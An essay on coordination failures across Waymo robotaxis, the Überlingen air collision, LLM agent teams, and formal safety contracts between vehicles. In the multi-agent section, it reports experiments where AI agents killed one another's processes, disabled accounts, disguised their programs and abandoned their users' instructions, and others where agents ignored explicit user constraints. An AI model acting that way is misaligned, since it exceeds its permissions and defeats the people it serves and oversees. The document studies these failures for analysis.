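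Waymo objects that the 1,593 long stops are a poor measure of how its cars affected traffic, because dark signals did not cause all of them. Some may have come from erratic drivers, congestion, or routine events such as waiting behind a stopped vehicle. It adds that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed help. Both points are fair. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

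The objection is weaker as a defence of the whole fleet. A robotaxi that waits behind a stationary vehicle may be waiting behind another robotaxi, and the filing does not count those stops separately. Daily averages also hide the change at 5 PM, because a fleet that crosses thousands of junctions smoothly in the afternoon can get stuck in the evening and still have a good average.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In its filing, Waymo mentioned only two cars that first responders had to move by hand, and it told the Commission that it could not speculate about the responders' experience. Both accounts can be true, because a car can delay emergency crews even if nobody has to move the car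 by hand.

Engineers presumably chose the waiting rule to keep cars from entering a junction when they shouldn't, and expected it to cause only short delays. But a car waiting in a live traffic lane is safe only as long as nobody urgently needs the lane, and someone is much more likely to need it during a city-wide blackout than on an ordinary evening.

### How a queue can stop half a fleet

Nothing in the waiting rule indicates that a few hours of easy driving could turn into a jam within an hour, but simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. All the figures here are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car.

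Suppose 800 cars share 10 helpers and each check takes half a minute. The helpers can then answer at most 20 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car requests help once per hour of driving. The fleet makes about 13 requests a minute, well below 20. If the requests come at random moments, more than four in five reach a free helper immediately. A car gets its answer after about half a minute, almost all of which is spent on the check itself.

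In a blackout, each car requests help with a dark signal once every 20 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars were driving, they would make 40 requests a minute, twice what the helpers can handle, so a queue forms. Because stopped cars meet no new signals and make no new requests, the queue stops growing when the cars still driving make only 20 requests a minute.

At that point each car alternates between 20 minutes of driving and some number of minutes, W, of waiting. The fleet makes 800 / (20 + W) requests a minute, and this must equal the 20 that the helpers can answer. So 20 + W = 800 / 20 = 40, and

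W = 40 − 20 = 20 minutes.

Each car now spends half its time waiting, so about 400 of the 800 are standing still at any moment. The wait is 20 minutes, and it results from a check that takes 30 seconds.

The same calculation for other rates of asking gives the following results.

| Driving time between requests | Time from request to answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | about half a minute | about 7 |
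| 45 minutes | about 45 seconds | about 13 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 600 |

A manager would hardly notice a difference if the time between requests fell from 60 to 45 minutes. Below 40 minutes, each minute less between requests adds a minute to the wait. Something similar may explain why Waymo's afternoon looked normal, because there is little warning before such a system reaches its limit. The filing does not explain why requests surged at 5 PM.

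The jam also builds quickly. Suppose all 800 cars are driving when the rate changes to one request per 20 minutes, and the requests come at random. The number of cars standing still after t minutes is roughly 400 × (1 − e^(−t/20)). That is about 160 after 10 minutes, 250 after 20 and 370 after 55, the time Waymo took to suspend its service after requests surged. Suspending the service doesn't empty the queue, because cars returning to the depot may have to cross more dark signals. Even if no car made another request, the helpers would need 20 minutes to answer the 400 already waiting.

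A rule for when cars ask for help can stop working as the fleet grows, even if each car behaves as it did before. Ten helpers who together answer 20 requests a minute can keep 400 cars moving if each car asks after 20 minutes of driving. With a fleet of 400, the helpers would be very busy, but most of the cars would be driving. With 400 more cars, the number driving stays at about 400 because the helpers cannot release cars any faster, so in effect all the extra cars stand in the road. This fits Waymo's explanation that it set up its confirmation checks during early deployment and now had to adjust them to its current scale.

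The model leaves out that real cars request help more often on some streets than on others, that helpers speed up or tire, and that a company can call in more staff. It also treats all requests alike. If someone knows which car is in front of an ambulance, a real dispatcher might answer that car first, but not otherwise.

### Robotaxis behind robotaxis

Soon after the blackout, before Waymo had explained what happened, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested some possible causes, labelled as speculation, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might also have taken down the mobile networks, leaving the cars unable to receive help. If the networks were working, the cars might have rejected the remote assistants' recommendations, or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort, queue and assign requests once there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo's blog post later described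 a spike in requests and a backlog, which supports the overload explanation but doesn't establish whether Waymo sorted requests poorly or simply received too many.

That difference matters because, as Smith points out, bad queue management can cause much longer delays than the staff shortage would alone. Photographs from that Saturday showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to release particular cars before others, which is hard if the software and the helpers treat every car as independent.

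Suppose a quarter of the answers in the invented example are useless because the car that gets permission to go is stuck behind one still waiting for permission, and has to ask again later. The helpers still answer 20 requests a minute but release only 15 cars. The wait rises from 20 minutes to 800/15 − 20, or about 33 minutes, and the number of stopped cars rises from 400 to 500. With more cars stopped, more of them have another robotaxi in front, so the share of useless answers may rise again. Extra staff would help, and so would a helper who could see the whole street and start at the front of the line.

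This resembles the line of cars waiting behind a plastic bag, except that here the cars delay each other through an office, so they can be on opposite sides of the city. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders, so firefighters and police who needed Waymo to move a car had to wait. City officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour.

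Waymo called the outage a novel challenge, and its experience with smaller outages had given it some reason for confidence. Smith considers the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans covering overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and roads obstructed by driverless cars. A federal advisory committee had recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024. The blackout therefore seems to have been an unlikely but foreseeable event that Waymo had not fully prepared for.

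### What Waymo changed after the blackout

Waymo reported two main technical fixes in its January filing. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they make fewer requests.

The alert gets someone to act sooner, but it doesn't increase the helpers' capacity. In the invented example, staff who reacted after ten minutes instead of fifty-five would face a queue of about 160 cars instead of 370. Marking the region reduces the requests that cause the queue, because cars drive longer between them. If a car that asked for help every 20 minutes now asks every 45, the queue almost disappears.

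The second fix adds the assumption that the mark is correct. Within a blacked-out region, a few signals may still work on backup power and others may come back one street at a time, so each car must still detect working signals for itself. Under the old checks, many helpers each judged one junction. One mark now influences every car in the area, so a wrong mark could give them all the same wrong context at once. Replacing a risk of overload with this risk of shared error may still be a good trade-off, especially if the cars recognise working signals reliably.

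At the hearing, Waymo also described a way to triage operational problems and more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline. It apologised for the disruption. In its filing, however, the company maintained that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the Commission needed to address with new rules.

State officials got new powers over such situations in 2026. Once officials declare an emergency zone, driverless cars inside must leave and no others may enter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reported in spring 2026 that the cars have two minutes to leave. A car in a 20-minute queue for confirmation could not meet that limit unless the order released it from waiting. Clearing a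 zone therefore depends on the cars' ability to move, which failed in December.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars stood still during the blackout when they should have moved, and on freeways in 2026 they drove into places they should have avoided.

Waymo describes the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a safety defect report it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix, Arizona, and entered scheduled construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked to make its cars better at recognizing closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

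The report gives two possible causes for the entries in May. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, much as a car might not recognise a police officer whose raincoat hides the uniform. The software may also, or instead, have "inappropriately" given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In that case, a car could have recognised the cones and driven between them anyway.

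Suppose a lorry drifts towards a robotaxi and the only free space is behind a row of cones. The car cannot both keep clear of the lorry and stay out of the closed lane, as its rules require, so its software must rank the two rules. If keeping clear of the lorry always comes first, a slight drift may send the car in among construction workers, but if staying out of the closed lane always comes first, the lorry may hit the car even when that lane is empty. The right choice depends on how close the lorry is and what is behind the cones, so no fixed ranking will be right every time.

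On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. NHTSA received the first version of the report on 17 June. Waymo owns all the cars and sent out the new software between 16 and 29 June, so none had to go to a garage. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave the zones more appropriate priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of scheduled closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

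The instruction to slow down is the kind of broad rule Marron and colleagues recommend, because it applies even when the car's location is uncertain. It limits the damage after an error and depends less, if at all, on the recognition that failed.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The return seems to have been gradual, since *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) still reported it as news on 29 July.

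### The entries that followed the update

The problem came back in the autumn. The documents for a new recall, 26E086, list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes three Waymo cars entering an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. These entries are presumably among the eight incidents.

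The June update did not remove the problem, but we can't tell from the published counts whether it made entries rarer per mile. The spring report lists 13 entries into construction zones in 38 days, and the autumn documents list 11 entries into closed lanes, which may be a wider category, in 40 days. Waymo also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, its fleet had grown by the autumn, and the number of freeway miles in each period is not public.

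Potter quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare relative to the size of the fleet, but they clustered on a few days instead of being spread out as isolated incidents should be. In the spring, 12 of the 13 entries fell on two days. In the autumn, six of the 11 fell on two days, if the three cars near Burlingame are among the eight. If 11 independent incidents happened at random over 40 days, the chance that two or more of those days would have at least three each is well under 1%.

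Most likely, several cars with the same software came upon the same closure, or similar ones, and made the same mistake. A fleet whose errors cluster like this is more dangerous to a road crew than you would expect from the average number of entries, because soon after one car drives through the cones, another may follow. But clustering also lets an operator treat the first entry as a warning and, by reacting within minutes, keep the remaining cars away from that closure.

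### A rolling roadblock

On 6 November, the day after the entries near Burlingame, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which one or more highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead where crews can remove debris or deal with an accident. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, remembers being confused by his first traffic break after moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

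The Waymo car tried to pass. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

A traffic break puts a temporary speed limit on the whole road without a sign, a cone or an entry in a closure schedule. Waymo's improvement for planned construction zones could not help, because nobody plans a traffic break far enough ahead to map it. Ordinary overtaking rules may even make matters worse. The patrol car drives slowly and keeps changing lanes, which leaves a free lane beside it, so a robotaxi that treats it as just another slow vehicle would find repeated chances to pass.

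Hogan knew no specific rule about traffic breaks, but he stayed behind the police because he reasoned that an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. A broad rule such as "when a police vehicle behaves strangely ahead, do not pass it" would have led to the same behavior. A designer can't simply extend that rule to "when anything strange happens, wait". Waiting was right on Interstate 280, but during the blackout it was wrong for hundreds of cars at dark junctions, where other people needed the road. Whether a car should wait by default therefore depends on who is behind it as well as what is in front of it.

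### The freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November and made the decision public six days later. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for testing driverless cars. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV spoke of an "imminent hazard to public safety" and of repeated incursions into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The DMV also cited the traffic break.

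Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, although the DMV has no authority outside its state. Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its operating areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to company information in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A nationwide pause makes sense if the cause is in the software the cars share, even if no closure in Miami had yet exposed it.

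The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways to them. It has set no date. Waymo says it is working with state officials to resume freeway service, and it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

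On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. The one for closed lanes, 26E086, appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars, including both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. As of 30 November Waymo had no software remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim.

That measure is crude and makes passengers' trips slower, but unlike the June update, it does not rely on the car recognising a closure. The update was meant to stop a car already on a freeway from entering a closed lane. A car that never enters a freeway cannot reach its closed lanes. By shrinking the operational design domain, Waymo made safety around these closures depend on the car's map and route planner instead of the part of the system that had failed. Planning a route that avoids freeways is a simpler task than recognising a closed lane.

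### An officer who disappears from view

The other November recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer and set off again. Waymo completed the software update for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

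The rule "obey a police officer who is directing traffic" requires a car to stop when the officer raises a hand, but doesn't specify how long the instruction lasts. Suppose a bus then blocks the car's view of the officer. If the instruction lapses when the car loses sight of the officer, the car may drive into traffic that the officer has just waved through while the bus was blocking its view. If the instruction lasts until the officer gives a new one, the car will wait indefinitely if the officer finishes work and walks away behind the bus.

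A time limit would settle the second case but not the first. If the car waits 15 seconds for the officer to reappear, it will move too early behind a long queue of buses, and too late for the drivers behind it when the junction is empty. People use other cues, such as whether the cross traffic is still moving. A car could do the same, but it would then rely on other drivers having understood the officer.

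When signals fail, people often direct traffic by hand. Police had to do so at some San Francisco junctions during the December blackout, according to Waymo's blog post. Updates that let cars cross dark signals more decisively, with fewer requests for human help, therefore rely more on a car's own ability to notice and remember an officer. The December outage and the later collision may not be causally connected. Still, an engineer who tested the dark-signal rule and the hand-signal rule separately could miss a fault that appears only when a car needs both.

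In November, NHTSA began to examine whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from driving past school buses with flashing red lights. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

The ban creates a new conflict between instructions. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police divert traffic onto a highway it is not allowed to use. It could disobey the officer, go beyond its permit, or stop in the road and ask remote assistance for help, along with every other robotaxi sent the same way.

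## Does the same thing happen with aircraft and software agents?

Waymo's cars share the road with drivers who improvise, while airliners have trained crews and written procedures for almost everything, and many software agents never act in the physical world. If conflicting orders and mistaken assumptions about a partner also cause failures in aircraft and software agents, the disorder of city streets can't fully explain such failures.

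### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft by radio. It first warns the crew of traffic and then, if the danger grows, advises a climb or a descent. The two units exchange messages so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. If both select the same direction at once, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its advice, a tie-breaker that the four cars yielding to the right did not have.

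One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings, and BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
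| 21:34:56 | Crew starts down; in the same second TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent |
| 21:34:58 | | Crew starts down |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

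All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

A copilot with no official function on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot briefly pulled back on the controls, then pushed forward again after the controller repeated the order. The controller, working from old information, said the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, although it had already started down. The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS descent by radio only 13 seconds before the collision, and the controller did not register the call.

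Either source of orders would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller had given the Boeing no new instruction, so obeying him meant staying level. The Tupolev, which obeyed him, lost 1,110 feet in the 36 seconds before the collision. An aircraft that followed TCAS at the Boeing's initial rate would have moved roughly 700 feet in that time. These figures give the approximate vertical distance between the two aircraft for each combination:

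| | Tupolev follows TCAS | Tupolev follows the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing follows TCAS | 1,400 feet | 0 feet (the collision) |
| Boeing follows the controller | 700 feet | 1,100 feet |

It was therefore more important for the crews to rank the two authorities the same way than to choose the best ranking, but the rules did not give them a common ranking. BFU found that the regulations on TCAS were "incomplete and partially contradictory". According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguity in the international rules had led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret them differently.

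In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets flight procedures, settled whether pilots should follow TCAS or a controller when the two conflict. Pilots must now follow TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This makes sense because TCAS gives the two aircraft matching instructions, and a controller who redirects one without knowing about those instructions can put them on a collision course.

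Settling the ranking in advance doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it. Swiss investigators reported in 2013 on two aircraft that came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had begun to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions. A later version of the TCAS software, 7.1, relies less on crews complying. It checks whether the other aircraft is moving as advised and can reverse its advice if both are going the same way.

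### What people decided

TCAS only gives advice, so people made most of the decisions that led to the collision. Managers at the Swiss control service had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested. The controller on duty noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. The Tupolev's commander chose between two instructions, and the Boeing's crew chose to trust TCAS.

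The automated part of the system worked, and the two units agreed on opposite manoeuvres, so Überlingen is only indirect evidence about autonomous systems. But an autopilot flying the Tupolev would have received the same two conflicting orders. Unless its designers had specified which order took priority, it could have made the same choice as the crew, though without hesitating.

### Failures in teams of AI agents

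In a team of AI agents, software makes these choices too. Each agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly reads a description of the situation, picks an action such as editing a file or messaging another agent, and receives the result. Developers usually assign the agents roles, such as programmer and tester.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 records of teams of language-model agents working on programming, mathematics and general tasks in seven software frameworks. Six experts first read 150 records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and derived types of failure from them. Three people then labelled samples independently and refined the definitions until they mostly agreed. A language model labelled the full collection, and its labels matched human ones 94% of the time. The teams' failure rates ranged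 from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the framework.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

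One team had all the information it needed to log in to a phone app but failed because its agents coordinated poorly. The supervising agent supplied an email address as the username. The agent operating the app had read documentation stating that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the logins kept failing.

The three categories do not cleanly separate specification problems from coordination problems. The largest item under misalignment between agents is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without any partner. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 3% of failures, and adding failures to ask for clarification brings the total to about 10%. The system design category also includes violations of clear rules, not just missing or ambiguous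 ones. For example, one team built a word game around a fixed list of words after users had explicitly told it not to.

Design still matters. Cemri and colleagues kept one framework's language model the same and raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points with clearer roles and by 15.6 with an added check against the overall goal. They conjecture that better models alone will not remove all these failures. Most of their records come from models that were old by 2026, such as GPT-4o, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current teams.

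### Agreeing on where but not on what

Newer models had similar trouble in a test with a good specification. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two agents a different feature to add to the same program. Human programmers had shown that the features were compatible by writing a joint solution, but the two features usually required changes to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

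Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still fail because they had never discussed what values the code should use. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out. They attributed another 32% to broken promises and 26% to poor communication.

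In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable because each added agent can fail. If each agent independently had an 83% chance of doing its part properly, two would succeed 69% of the time, three 57% and four 47%. The real teams of three and four did worse, which suggests that the agents also interfered with one another.

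Tests like this one use tasks selected because agents are likely to conflict in them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), which introduces another such test, cautions that its results show how well agents handle conflicts and can't be used to predict how often conflicts arise in practice.

### A thousand agents with few instructions

Some much larger teams have done well with little guidance. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the rest helpers, and gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from an earlier proof. It gave no further instructions on how to organise the work. The agents used a shared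 database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

The earlier proof took dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and duplicated work (Columbia University's DAPLab, 2026). A shared map of which statements depended on which solved the problem, and the database served a similar purpose in the later experiment.

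The 1,000 agents' instructions specified the result exactly but did not fully specify the method. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an agent can use another agent's result without trusting the agent that produced it. In CooperBench, by contrast, an agent's only evidence that a piece of code existed was often its partner's claim.

*Agents in Games* (2026), from a lab at the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes another team with a vague goal. The lab put 50 agents into the video game Minecraft for three hours and told them to "Build a thriving civilization." The agents cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds and spent much of the run in crowded shelters, rationing food. Nobody had assigned a leader, but the first agent in the directory became one, and the others messaged it for approval. The order of an arbitrary list, such as an alphabetical one, can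 thus determine which agent takes the lead, even though nobody designed it to.

Conflicting instructions produced worse behaviour. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They killed one another's processes, disabled accounts and disguised their own programs.

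The outcome depended on the model. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Even a truce could not satisfy all three users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. As at Überlingen, nobody had ranked the orders in advance, so the agents made up their own ranking.

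### Working with strangers

People who work together for years develop conventions that newcomers don't know. A driver who flashes the headlights may mean "go ahead" in one country and "I'm not stopping" in another. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating successfully, at the first meeting, with partners one hasn't trained with.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

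Two programs that train together soon settle on one of the nine, say lever 4, and score 1 every time, while another pair may settle on lever 7. If a program from the first pair then plays with one from the second, each pulls the lever it learned and they score nothing. On average, programs that trained separately match one time in nine and score 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if they both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

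Training together rewards any convention that works, however arbitrary, and testing with the same partner cannot show that the convention may fail with a new one. Hu and colleagues addressed this by shuffling the labels of interchangeable levers separately for each partner during training. "Lever 4" then means something different to each partner, so the convention stops working and both learn to pick the tenth lever. The designer must know which features are interchangeable, which is easy for levers but hard for traffic.

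Copies of one language model can act alike without communicating directly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of a shared project the same name. Two of those agents picked at random would match at least 35% of the time, even though the choice of names was almost unlimited. Similarly, agents selling the same product matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listing, without a private channel.

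This sameness would help in the lever game, where the players must choose alike, but it hurts when agents need to choose differently, as when they divide up work or take turns. Agents sharing a system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. The same tendency causes identical cars to make the same errors.

Agents from different companies are a better test of cooperation between strangers. *Patterns and problems* predicts that their behaviour will vary more, but its own experiments used only Claude models. Failures in teams with one owner are a poor guide to failures in teams with several. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures between agents that serve different people and keep their memories private. Three of the types that Cemri and colleagues found (repeated steps, lost conversation history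 and conversation resets) do not arise there, because they depend on a shared process. These made up about 21% of the failures in their collection. Other types occur instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs.

### Pausing, undoing and trying again

Software agents can often stop without hurting anyone, which is a large advantage over vehicles. A programming agent that doesn't understand its partner can leave the file unchanged and ask. If it has already made a bad change to a separate copy, it can discard the copy. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds and couldn't wait, because flying level also had consequences. A car can stop, but that can cause problems too, as it did when hundreds stopped in live traffic lanes during the San Francisco blackout.

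Pausing is more harmful when an agent controls something people are using. One of the three agents in the language dispute reasoned that an endless fight could make the live system unusable. An agent that claims a task in a shared database and then waits may also keep others from doing it, much as a car stopped in a junction blocks other traffic.

Engineers can also repeat a software conflict easily, which they could not safely do with real airliners. Anthropic's 120 runs per model give a rough estimate of how often a dispute ends in force. The estimate holds only for those models and that set-up, and a new version may behave differently.

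The small vocabulary of TCAS gives aircraft an advantage. "Climb" means the same thing in every cockpit, while two software agents that write to each other in English can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Software agents, in turn, can stop and ask a person far more often than a fleet of cars can, provided that somebody is there to answer, whereas an aircraft in flight can ask but can't stop. Even with these advantages, a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. Anderson argues this for AI agents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, and Sifakis found the same for vehicles.

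## Can contracts between vehicles guarantee safety?

Engineers can sometimes choose what each member of a group promises so that together the promises guarantee the whole group's safety. They write each promise as a contract of the form "if my surroundings satisfy assumption A, I guarantee G". The assumption is unavoidable on a shared road, because a car can rule out being hit by others only by staying off the road. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, which can do nothing to stop its neighbours from driving into it.

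### Two cars and two promises

Suppose one car follows another. The front car's contract guarantees that the car will never brake harder than 8 m/s². The rear car's contract guarantees that it will not hit the front car, assuming the front car stays within that limit. Because the first contract guarantees what the second assumes, an engineer can combine them and conclude unconditionally that the rear car will not hit the front one. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, works here because the front car's guarantee doesn't depend on the rear car, so the argument is not circular.

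Contracts can fail to guarantee safety when each vehicle's promise depends on the other's. For example, two cars face each other across a one-lane bridge, and each has the contract "if you stay off the bridge, I will stay off too". If both drive onto the bridge, they crash, but neither has broken its contract because the other did not stay off. Using these contracts to prove that the bridge stays empty would be circular, because the proof would have to assume that at least one car stays off.

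Engineers avoid this circular reasoning by ordering the promises in time. Each car now promises to stay off the bridge for the next tenth of a second if every car has stayed off until now. If both cars are off the bridge at the start, the condition holds, so both stay off for the first tenth of a second. The condition then holds for the second tenth, and so on. Each step relies only on promises that the cars have already kept. This proof by induction needs a safe starting point, because if one car is already on the bridge, neither contract requires its car to stay off.

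### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The best known gives the smallest safe gap between two cars in one lane:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if that is negative. The symbols mean the following:

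- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car must then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking it assumes of the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, assuming the worst case, that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the fourth is the front car's braking distance.

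Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, by which time it is travelling at 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. So

d = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the gap shrinks below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents collisions is another induction. The cars can't touch until the gap has shrunk below d, and a gap of d leaves the rear car just enough room to respond and stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, but only for movement along the lane.

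The required distance depends heavily on b_max, the front car's maximum braking, which the rear car cannot measure. If the rear car assumed that the front car could stop instantly, it would need to stay 65.4 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values define what every driver may assume about the others.

Cooperation can also change the safe gap. If the front car agreed by radio to brake no harder than 4 m/s², the safe gap would fall to 15.4 metres. The two lorries that close up to save fuel rely on the same kind of agreement. But the rear vehicle then depends on a limit that the front one may have to exceed if a child runs into the road, so the group needs a safe way to return to the longer gap.

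### Ice under the rear car

The rear car is 40.4 metres behind when it drives onto ice that halves its braking to 2 m/s². The front car is still on dry road. With b_min = 2, the formula gives

d = 10.25 + 21² / 4 − 25 = 95.5 metres.

The rear car has kept the distance its contract required, but the gap is 55 metres too short, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car can hit it at almost 15 m/s (53 km/h).

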